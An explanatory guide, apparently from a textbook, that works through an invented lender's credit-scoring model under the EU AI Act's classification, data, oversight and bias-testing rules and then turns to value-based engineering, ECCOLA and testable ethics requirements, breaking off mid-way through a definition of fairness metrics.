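Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The lender's model is therefore on the list, but a detector for forged applications would not be.

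A system on the list still falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her economic situation or reliability. The lender's model does this when it predicts from an applicant's records whether she will repay, so it stays in the category even though it only makes recommendations and a loan officer reviews every recommended refusal. A tool that only checked whether an application form was complete might qualify for the exemption, but its maker would have to document the reasoning and register the tool.

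The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. They were still a draft in June, when Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarised them.

The team must also work out whether the lender is a provider, a deployer, or both. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The lender builds the model for its own use, so it is both and has both sets of duties. If it bought the model from another company, it would usually be only a deployer, unless it put its own name on the product or substantially modified it.

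Classification as high-risk adds the Act's requirements to the lender's list of constraints in the specification, with the head of legal as their owner. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. However, the requirements still affect work done long before launch, because the provider must have technical documentation ready by then and the finished system must be built with data that meet the Act's criteria. If nobody recorded where the data came from or who assigned the labels, the team may be unable to reconstruct this two years later.

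### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The lender's duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

A system in use before its deadline falls under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could try to avoid the duties by launching in November 2027, but this would be risky because lenders retrain their models, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant change of design. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

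### Article 10, clause by clause

Article 10 contains the Act's data requirements. It covers the data developers use to train a model, the validation data they use to tune it, and the test data they set aside for an independent check. Its second paragraph lists what a provider's data practices must address. The right-hand column shows what the invented lender might record.

| Clause | Subject | The lender's entry |
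|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | Design choices | The model predicts default within two years and does not use postcodes |
| 10(2)(b) | Collection, origin and, for personal data, original purpose | Loan files from every branch, which staff created to administer the loans |
| 10(2)(c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | One rule for "defaulted", with a record of who relabelled the older files |
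| 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Three missed payments in a row indicate failure to repay |
| 10(2)(e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | The number of repaid and defaulted loans in each group |
| 10(2)(f) | Examination for possible bias | A comparison of wrongful refusal rates, and of labels across branches |
| 10(2)(g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate that bias | Relabel the files from the branch that counted one missed payment as a default |
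| 10(2)(h) | Gaps in the data and how to address them | No outcomes exist for people whom the lender refused |

The original purpose matters under clause (b) because staff collected the loan files to run the loans, and training a model is a different purpose. The legal department has to decide whether data protection law allows this reuse, and it should do so before the team starts its feasibility study, which uses the same files.

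Clause (d) deals with proxies, and a team can easily fill it with boilerplate. A useful entry states the assumption specifically enough to test, such as "Three missed payments in a row indicate failure to repay." Staff can check the files for borrowers who missed three payments in a row and then repaid in full, and if they find many, the lender needs a better label.

Clause (f) covers biases likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Lending is one such case, because a lender that follows its model learns only whether the applicants it approved repay. If the first version wrongly treats self-employed applicants in group B as bad risks, the lender refuses them, and the next year's records contain no loans to such people that could correct the mistake. The lender could instead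 approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. That costs money and may leave some of them in debt, so it needs its own budget and someone responsible for it.

The third paragraph requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. The law therefore doesn't demand perfect records, but it makes no such allowance for relevance or representativeness. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets can meet these criteria, so a lender with few records from group B may add some from another source.

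Under the fourth paragraph, the data must reflect the place, circumstances, behaviour and function for which the provider intends the system. The lender could break this requirement without changing the model. If every training record came from a city branch where staff met the borrower, the data might fit poorly once the lender accepted online applications from the whole country. The specification should therefore state where and for whom the model may be used, so that the sales department can't extend its use without a new check.

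### Risk management, human oversight and the rights assessment

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system does. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduces them in a set order. It first removes what it can through design, then adds controls for what remains, and finally informs users and, where appropriate, trains them. The provider must also consider vulnerable groups, which for a lender would include people already deep in debt. The remaining risk has to be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't specify who decides this, so the lender has to name someone.

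The eighth paragraph of Article 9 is the most useful part of the article for a specification. It requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes into use, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This makes it a legal duty to set a ceiling before seeing the results, which the lender did as good practice. But the law doesn't set the ceiling itself. A provider that chose a ceiling of 40% for wrongful refusals would have defined a threshold in advance, and an authority would have to argue that it was inappropriate for the system's purpose.

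Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the lender, an officer with 80 files to review in a morning probably can't provide the required oversight, even if the software has an override button. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

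Under Article 27, some deployers have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment covers:

- how the lender will use the system in its own processes
- how long and how often it will use it
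- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- what specific harms they may suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the lender will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The lender must send the results to the national authority and update the assessment when something changes. It can take much of the content from the impact assessment the team drafted before design began. The 2026 amendment also lets the lender include or refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar document EU privacy law already requires for risky processing.

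The Act has no scale for rating these harms. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that could serve as a model. For each right, the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. That seems sensible for lending, because an average could hide a serious risk of discrimination among several rights that the lending model hardly affects.

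### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Examining data for bias can require personal data whose use the law restricts. If groups A and B differ in ethnic origin, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can compare their wrongful refusal rates. But ethnic origin is special category data, which EU law protects more strictly than other personal data. The category also includes data on health, religion, political opinions and a few other matters. Organisations may not process such data without a specific legal ground. Age and sex are not special category data, so a lender comparing younger and older applicants would not face this restriction.

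Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to find and correct bias. The 2026 regulation replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which keeps the permission for those providers and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union explained that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias also occurs outside the high-risk categories. It gave the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep some groups from public services.

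The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and six conditions apply to everyone:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents and controls that access.
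4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Taken literally, the fourth condition would stop the lender from giving an outside auditor access to the data. The fifth creates a problem if the model becomes biased again after a correction, because the lender may already have deleted the data that would reveal the new bias. Before it collects any data, the lender should therefore plan when it will test and how long it will need the data. Even under Article 4a, the lender would still have to ask people about their ethnic origin. Some would decline, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't.

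The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the Commission's proposal for this extension on 20 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they wanted the processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text largely meets these concerns. It requires strict necessity in every case and applies the same six conditions to the newly included organisations. It also limits their permission to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, though this category is still broad.

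Article 4a permits these organisations to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. The obligation in Article 10 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a already applies so that these providers can start testing well before the December 2027 deadline.

### Turning three clauses into requirements

The Act's clauses are too general to test a system against, so the lender has to find the terms the law leaves open and replace them with measurable ones. The lender's figures below are invented.

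| Clause | Words left open | The lender's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10(3), on errors | "to the best extent possible" | Every branch labels a loan "defaulted" after three missed payments in a row. Two employees check 300 random files, and at most 2% of the labels may break the rule. |
| 10(3), on representativeness | "sufficiently representative" | The test data include at least 385 repaid loans from each group. |
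| 14(4), on overriding the system | "as appropriate and proportionate" | An officer can reverse any recommendation without asking a supervisor. Each quarter, officers review 50 old files with recommendations that staff know to be wrong, and must reverse at least 40. |

The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" leaves the lender the most to decide. The lender first has to decide whom the data should represent. It should represent all applicants, because the lender intends to use the model on all of them, but its repayment records cover only the people it approved. The lender then has to decide which characteristics matter. Group membership does, and income, region and type of employment may too. The more of these it combines, the fewer records it has for each combination.

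Finally, it has to decide how much data is enough, which depends on what it wants to measure. Suppose the lender wants to know each group's wrongful refusal rate to within three percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, and expects a rate of about 10%. The number of repaid loans it needs from each group is

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 385.

In the lender's usual mix, only 80 of every 1,000 loans are repaid loans from group B, so a random sample would need about 4,800 loans to include 385 of them. If the lender instead drew extra loans from group B, about 480 from that group would be enough. The test data would then no longer mirror the applicants, and the lender would have to adjust for this when calculating overall results. But the data would represent group B much better for this test than a proportional sample with too few people from that group.

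The law doesn't specify the margin of three percentage points. A lender that accepted six points would need only about 96 repaid loans from each group, and could also claim that its data were sufficiently representative. National authorities can't yet enforce Article 10 against lenders, so nobody knows what margin they will accept. The lender can best protect itself by recording why it chose three points. An authority may disagree with the reason, but it couldn't assess a bare statement that the data are "sufficiently representative".

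### The missing technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of this detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. Organisations don't have to use it, but if they do, the law presumes that they comply with the duties it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards in 2023, before the Act became law.

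EN 18286 was the first of these standards to appear. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider uses to make sure it follows the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced its publication in July, but only the October date matters for the presumption of compliance.

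EN 18286 helps our lender relatively little. It covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that the lender's data meet Article 10. If the lender is a bank, it can also meet most of Article 17 by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, although it must still take the standard into account.

The separate standards that CEN and CENELEC have been drafting on dataset quality (prEN 18284) and managing bias (prEN 18283) would be more useful to the lender. The team should check their status in the Official Journal when the project starts and again before testing. The team can take measures and vocabulary from a draft, but following it gives no legal protection. Where no harmonised standard covers a requirement, Article 17 requires the provider to document how else it will comply, and the lender could include its derivation of 385 loans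 in that documentation.

Whoever writes these standards may decide what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was not transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant wanted the committees' minutes and working documents made public and a better balance of societal interests among the participants.

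The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She still asked the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. These are only suggestions, but the concern behind them is reasonable, because an applicant from group B has a stake in the required sample size but is unlikely to have a seat on the committee that sets it.

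### Comparable laws elsewhere

Other jurisdictions have adopted some of the same duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, classifies loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies must manage the risks of such systems, provide for human supervision and, as far as technically feasible, explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. In the United States, federal law has long required lenders, whether or not they use a model, to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them that they may ask for the reasons. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including by using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that also covered lending, but in 2025 it postponed the start from February to June 2026. Because these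 dates can change, a team should check the current statute when it writes the specification and again before launch.

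## Finding out which values are at stake and ranking them

The lender's legal duties cover discrimination and oversight, but applicants may also care about things the law barely addresses, such as being heard before they are refused. IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for finding out what such people value and turning those values into requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved it in June 2021, and it became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in November 2022. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) recommends the process for organisations of any size and all kinds of products, including AI systems.

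Value-based Engineering is the fuller method built around the standard. Its main author, Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the standard. Most of the evidence for the method comes from her and her former doctoral student Till Winkler, who also belonged to the group.

### Describing the system and choosing whom to ask

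The team first writes a concept of operations, which outlines what the system will do, who will use it and where, what data it will handle and which outside services it will depend on. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, want the team to examine those services too, because a supplier's problems can harm the people the system affects. At a telemedicine start-up they studied, a hack of the cloud provider could have exposed patients' data even if the company's own computers were secure. If a supplier won't give the team enough access to check its service, the team may need to find another.

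The team also imagines the system in widespread use over a long period. *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) gives the standard's time frame as 20 years. Scale matters for lending because an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can try another, but if every lender used the same model, the others would refuse her too.

Next, the team lists the direct stakeholders, who use or buy the system, and the indirect stakeholders, whom it affects although they rarely or never use it. The lender's loan officers are direct stakeholders, while applicants and their families are indirect ones. According to Winkler, the standard's list of people to consider includes children, people who can't read, regulators, competitors and hackers, who could show the team how others might abuse the system.

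### Three questions instead of a list of principles

The team puts three questions to representatives of these groups, each drawn from a theory in moral philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, word them roughly as follows:

- Consequences (utilitarianism): if the system were in wide use, which human, social, economic or other values would it help or harm?
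- Virtues (virtue ethics): how would it change the character of the people it affects in the long run?
- Duties (duty ethics): which personal principles does it affect that are so important that society should preserve them?

If the system is for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on that tradition.

In the telemedicine project, the question about consequences produced the most ideas, and the question about virtues produced the most original ones. For example, when asked about virtues, participants worried that doctors who rated one another could become greedy and dishonest. A team that asks only about benefits and harms could easily miss this risk, because the change is slow and no single rating causes it.

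Spiekermann and Winkler object to starting from published lists of AI principles, which usually include fairness, privacy and transparency, because such lists leave out values that matter in a particular setting. In 2017, when a user said she was sad, an American Alexa device replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while the Russian assistant Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The choice between these answers involves compassion and toughness, which the usual lists don't mention.

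Lists may also influence what people notice. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers. This group concluded that helpfulness was the most important value, since customers wanted staff to come quickly. Talking to customers may have made the difference, whether or not the students had read a list, which weakens the evidence against lists but is still a good reason to talk to customers.

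Asking people for "values" isn't enough by itself. Winkler ran an experiment in which 293 people, mostly students, wrote down what a navigation app should never lack. He asked some of them for goals or needs, others for values under one of two definitions, and a control group for user requirements. He and a second coder broke the answers down into system requirements, and 162 other people rated samples of these for their effects on five kinds of sustainability, from individual to environmental. The only significant difference in the ratings was a slight disadvantage for one of the definitions of values. Participants spent about five minutes on the task and never saw the three questions, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

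### Grouping and ranking the answers

The answers are usually disorganized, and a specialist whom the standard calls a value lead has to sort them. A core value is one that people want for its own sake and that is central to the system. The value lead groups each core value with the instrumental values that help to achieve it. In the telemedicine project, control over health data, data security and anonymity all served the core value of privacy.

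One way to find the core values is to count how often each value comes up, but Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequently mentioned values can displace more important ones. The value lead therefore checks the groups of values with the stakeholders. At this stage, laws and published principles also help fill gaps that stakeholders leave. For example, few patients would think to ask for their data in a format they can take to another provider, but European data protection law gives them a right to it.

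Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The standard has seven criteria for this:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation doesn't use people merely as a means to an end.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own principles.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has already adopted.
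5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Some of these criteria are better suited to deciding whether to build the system at all. Winkler points out, for instance, that the first doesn't help much in ranking individual values.

If the order is still unclear, the standard provides five tests from the German philosopher Max Scheler. One value is higher than another if it lasts longer, is harder to divide, depends less on other values, satisfies people more deeply, or depends less on a particular person or thing to carry it. Happiness, for example, is higher than convenience because it lasts longer.

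### From a value to a design

The team next writes ethical value requirements, which state what the organisation or the technology must do for each value. The standard gives the example of an airport body scanner. The core value is passengers' privacy, which includes not exposing their figures. The ethical value requirement is that the system protect the privacy of body images. The more specific system requirement is to show suspicious items on a generic outline of a body instead of on the passenger's own image. The team numbers each link in this chain and records it in a "value register" so that a tester or auditor can later trace the chain.

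In risk-based design, the team identifies what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and adds a control against each realistic threat. These steps are enough for most requirements. If failure could seriously harm someone's health or break the law, the team also assesses how bad the damage would be and how likely each threat is, and documents the remaining risk.

The method covers design more thoroughly than later stages. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compares several frameworks and rates the IEEE 7000 series as covering data and training fully, but deployment and monitoring only in part.

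### A telemedicine company that ranked its values

The start-up planned to let patients talk to a general practitioner by video and get a referral to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly. Its business plan already contained 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and flexibility.

Spiekermann and Winkler identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, including students who might want a sick note on exam days, older people without internet access, uninsured members of foreign minorities, and young doctors who didn't yet have the reputation to earn a good rating. The three questions produced 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. In their 2022 article, they report that innovation management students did this work for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, and they give totals of 63 positive values and 54 harms. These lower figures probably count each value once, and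 they are fairer to compare with the 12 in the business plan. Because students did the work, older patients and uninsured migrants may have had little direct say.

After several days of analysis, the value lead reduced the material to 14 core values. The researchers discussed these with the chief executive and recommended putting knowledge first, which would have turned the service into a platform where doctors helped one another with difficult diagnoses. He chose equality instead, because he wanted every patient to have access to good specialists regardless of money or insurance. Trustworthiness came second and accuracy third.

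The two rankings implied different products. A platform for doctors would have stored and shared a lot of patient data and needed strong security, while the chief executive's version kept data to a minimum and passed patients on quickly. His choice led to requirements such as these:

| Core value | What it involves | What the company needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Specialists accept the patients sent to them | Recruit specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price |
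| Equality | Doctors don't take less care over uninsured patients | Hide insurance status from the doctor on the video call |
| Privacy | Patients give informed consent | Explain the use of data clearly, make consent voluntary and make it easy to decline |

Recruiting specialists is not a software task, but the promise of equality could not be kept without them. A conventional specification might well have left out their recruitment.

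The participants had warned that ratings could breed distrust among doctors, but the chief executive was unwilling to listen. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations and gave up the ratings after they declined to cooperate. The exercise identified a real problem, though it can't show that the recommended product would have done better. It also came too late, a year into the project, after he had settled on his idea.

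Reports of other uses give less detail. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes workshops that the consultancy msg Plaut held for an Austrian education provider, whose new business system includes an AI assistant. The consultancy involved the provider's works council and believes this built trust, but reports no measurements. A talk titled *Value based engineering* covered an AI system for finding talent in Africa and went as far as ethical value requirements. The technology chief of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that the method would change "80–85%" of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method to a finished product, a career-counselling chatbot, to find values and failures to respect them in its conversations.

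### ECCOLA, a lighter alternative

A small team may not have days to sort values. ECCOLA, a method for agile teams (which develop software in short cycles called sprints), has 21 cards on eight themes in AI ethics. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) explains that each card contains the reason its topic matters, suggested actions and an example. The team picks the relevant cards for a sprint, discusses them, and at the end reviews what it planned and chooses cards for the next sprint.

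According to *ECCOLA* (2020), a product owner should end up with user stories, short requirements written from a user's point of view. For the lender, one might be, "As a refused applicant, I want to know the main reason so that I can correct a mistake." *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) describes a project that turned workshop notes into user stories for passenger flow in a digital terminal.

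| | Value-based Engineering | ECCOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A trained value lead, outside participants and a good deal of documentation | A deck of cards and a discussion in each sprint |
| Coverage | From the business idea to technical controls, including suppliers | Eight themes based on European Commission and IEEE guidelines |
| What it leaves out | A method for choosing stakeholders | A duty to consult outsiders, and a ranking that lasts beyond one sprint |

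ECCOLA requires few resources partly because developers can answer the questions themselves. A developer can even use the cards alone. The lender's team might draw a card on fairness and have a useful discussion without learning what a refused applicant thinks is fair. The cards are also based on existing guidelines, so a team could miss a value that those guidelines omit, such as helpfulness in the fashion shop.

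Early tests suggested that the cards make developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics. However, *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) noted that nobody had yet analysed the method beyond its development and initial validation. More attention is also a modest result, since a team can discuss a problem without changing the software.

### Who gets invited

Winkler finds that the standard lists many kinds of stakeholder but gives no method for choosing among them and no indication of when the team has enough. More than half of the kinds listed are experts of some sort. A team could follow the standard by inviting lawyers, engineers and a consumer representative, without ever meeting an applicant.

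A ranking of values by the development team alone may differ from one by the public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) surveyed people about 12 values and found that AI practitioners rated them less important, on average, than other groups did.

Spiekermann and Winkler recommend inviting critics and organisations that speak for minorities, and accept that the company may have to pay them. Winkler adds that the team should use stand-ins only when it can't reach the people they represent. Neither suggestion includes a point at which to stop inviting people. A rule from interview research is to continue until new participants raise no new values, though this works only if the team keeps looking for people unlike those it has already met.

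### Whether managers may overrule a ranking

In the telemedicine case, the chief executive rejected the ranking the researchers recommended, and nothing in the method stopped him. Spiekermann and Winkler write that executives shouldn't decide by "brute force" and need the real consent of the stakeholder representatives, but this is only a recommendation. A manager can reject almost any inconvenient ranking by citing the criterion that the company must be able to commit to the values in its business mission.

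The main safeguard is that executives must sign the priorities, and the value register records who disagreed. A manager may hesitate to sign a ranking that every applicant opposed. The weakness, as Winkler notes, is that the managers responsible for a piece of work also approve what the project discloses about it. He also considers the value lead too powerful, because the same person identifies the values, negotiates between groups and writes the record.

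Managers probably need the final say, since they answer for the product. For that to be acceptable, the stakeholder representatives should at least receive the full record, including their own objections, without needing approval from the manager who overruled them.

### Whether values can be ranked at all

Scheler held that values have a natural order and that ethical behaviour therefore means choosing the higher one. Many people would dispute this. Value sensitive design, the older approach from which Value-based Engineering developed, treats values as delicately balanced and looks for solutions that keep all of them intact.

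The standard's examples are too easy to show whether the test works in harder cases. Few people need a test to rank fairness above convenience. The lender has to compare fairness with protecting people from debts they can't repay, and both are lasting and worth having for their own sake.

A ranking also doesn't determine how much of one value is worth giving up for another. Even if fairness ranks above privacy, the lender shouldn't necessarily collect every applicant's ethnic origin to measure fairness slightly better. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that the ranking sets priorities for development and isn't meant for trading values off. With a limited budget, though, working on one value first can mean never getting to another. A ranking is most useful for deciding where to spend effort and for revealing disagreements. It is least useful when two requirements directly conflict.

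### Whether the process fits short development cycles

The standard works with any development method, according to its introduction. As of July 2023, however, Winkler knew of no published adaptation for agile teams. He saw a tension between these teams' preference for quick results and the standard's planning and documentation.

Much of this work doesn't have to happen in every sprint. Applicants' values will probably change more slowly than the software, so a team can interview applicants and rank the values before development starts, then revisit the ranking when it has pilot results or wants to use the system for new people. ECCOLA's cards could help between these rounds. Postponing the first interviews and ranking is riskier, as the telemedicine company found.

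### The lender's four values

The invented lender holds workshops with three groups: 12 past applicants, half of them from group B and half of them refused; eight loan officers; and six debt advisers from a local charity, who know what happens to borrowers later. It pays the applicants and the charity for their time. Some of the answers are:

| | Consequences | Virtues | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
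| Applicants | Refused people borrow elsewhere at higher rates | People learn to give whatever answers the model rewards | Don't judge me by people who resemble me |
| Loan officers | Decisions are faster, but conversations are shorter | Officers get out of the habit of judging for themselves | Hear people out before refusing them |
| Debt advisers | Some borrowers can't pay their rent | Borrowing becomes a habit | Don't profit from a loan you expect to do harm |

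The value lead sorts the answers into four core values: fairness, respect, financial security and privacy. Speed isn't a core value because people want it only for what it brings them. Each group then ranks the four, with 1 as the most important.

| | Applicants | Loan officers | Debt advisers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Respect | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Financial security | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
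| Privacy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Privacy ranks last, and the other three values tie. Comparing them in pairs doesn't break the tie, because two of the three groups put fairness above respect, two put respect above financial security, and two put financial security above fairness. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. Any order the lender chooses will go against a majority of the groups on at least one pair.

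The standard's criteria help to break the circle. The lender puts fairness first because discrimination is illegal and because it has already committed to a limit on wrongful refusals in each group. Between the other two, it follows the majority and puts respect above financial security. The applicants chose the same order, which is some reassurance, since they bear most of the consequences. Ranking privacy last affects only how far the lender goes beyond data protection law, which it must follow in any case.

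| Rank | Core value | Ethical value requirement | Threat to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fairness | Don't wrongly refuse people in one group much more often than in the other | Old records that label one missed payment as a default |
| 2 | Respect | Let applicants explain their circumstances before an officer confirms a refusal | Officers with too many files who confirm recommendations unread |
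| 3 | Financial security | Don't recommend a loan that would leave the borrower unable to pay essential bills | Records that leave out debts to other lenders |
| 4 | Privacy | Show an applicant's data only to staff who handle the application | A shared database that the sales team can search |

The board's ethics leader signs the ranking. The debt advisers still think financial security should come first, and the value register records their objection. The requirements need more work, because a tester can't yet check phrases such as "much more often" or "essential bills".

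## Writing ethics requirements that can be tested

Two testers could read "much more often" differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Aydemir and Dalpiaz (2018), in *A Roadmap for Ethics-Aware Software Engineering*, divide the work of getting from a value to a tested system into five phases, which a team repeats for as long as people build and use the software:

1. Articulation: find out and analyse the values of everyone involved.
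2. Specification: turn those values into system behaviour.
3. Implementation: build the behaviour.
4. Verification: check the software against the specification.
5. Validation: check the software against the values people stated at the start.

Specifying the requirement is the hard step. If a customer asks that "the system shall be gender neutral", somebody has to find every place where gender could matter and state how the system should behave there. For a lender, these places might include the titles on the application form, the wording of letters and any model input that correlates with gender.

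Separating verification from validation is also useful because a model can meet every written requirement and still seem unfair to applicants. In *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems*, Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023) recommend the five phases after finding that many methods for ethical AI are too vague to act on and leave principles open to conflicting interpretations. They also want ways to measure the quality of requirements. Neither paper offers evidence that projects following the phases do better.

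### User stories and the Ethical Requirements Stack

Many teams already write requirements as user stories, which name a role, a goal and a reason. *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) defines an ethical user story as one that also has an ethical reference, a link to the part of an ethics framework behind it. The paper's template also includes acceptance criteria. In an example from a port project, a passenger wants the system not to store her data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The story refers to ECCOLA's card on privacy and data, and its acceptance criteria include following data protection law and anonymising or destroying identifying data "within the legal time frame". EU law generally sets no fixed number of days for this, so someone would still have to give the tester a specific limit.

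Halme and colleagues studied 689 user stories, 435 by students and 254 from the port project. The students took no longer to write an ethical story than an ordinary one, and averaged 18 minutes across the 102 stories for which they reported a time. In the port project, eight researchers wrote the stories from workshop notes. The study therefore shows that such stories are feasible to write, but gives less evidence about whether companies would write them unaided or build what they describe. Halme and colleagues also accept that stories alone can't establish whether a system is ethical.

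A long list of stories is hard to connect back to a value. Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026), in *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, arrange requirements in four layers. A theme is a broad principle, an epic is a strategic objective, a feature is something the system needs to have, and a story is a piece of work for a developer. They illustrate the layers with privacy in a fitness tracking app:

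| Layer | Privacy example |
|---|---|
| Theme | Comply with EU data protection law, including consent and deletion |
| Epic | Users can withdraw consent to data collection at any time |
| Feature | User-friendly consent screens with permission controls |
| Story | Users can view, change or delete their data at any time |

The layers help a team trace a story to the principle it serves, although the links here are weak. Deleting data isn't part of a consent screen, so a team could finish the feature without implementing the story. The bottom layer also leaves out whether deletion covers backup copies, how quickly it has to happen, how anyone would check it, and who is responsible for it.

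### Six parts of a testable requirement

A tester needs a subject, an action, a condition, a measurement, a threshold and an owner. With invented details, the deletion story could become:

| Part | Deletion requirement |
|---|---|
| Subject | The app, its databases and its backups |
| Action | Delete the user's personal data |
| Condition | When the user asks, except for records the law requires the company to keep |
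| Measurement | Delete 20 test accounts, then search every database and backup for their data |
| Threshold | Nothing left after 30 days |
| Owner | Data protection officer |

Most disagreements come out while the team fills in such a table. An engineer may object that backups last 90 days, in which case the company has to change either the backups or the promise. The team should also record the value behind the requirement and the reason for the threshold. This extends the link from value to design in Spiekermann and Winkler's ethical value requirements.

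### Three ways to measure fairness

Choosing how to measure fairness is itself an ethical decision. Let G be a loan applicant's group, and let D be 1 if the model recommends approval and 0 if it recommends refusal. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of applicants in group A for whom the model recommends approval.

Equal selection rates require

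P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The moral claim is that each group should get the same share of the benefit, whatever the records predict. This is most convincing when the records are suspect, as with the branch that counted one missed payment as a default, and less convincing when a loan would harm the borrower. US employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's as a sign of adverse impact (Vasconcelos and Canedo, *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*).

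Equal error rates require

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B) and
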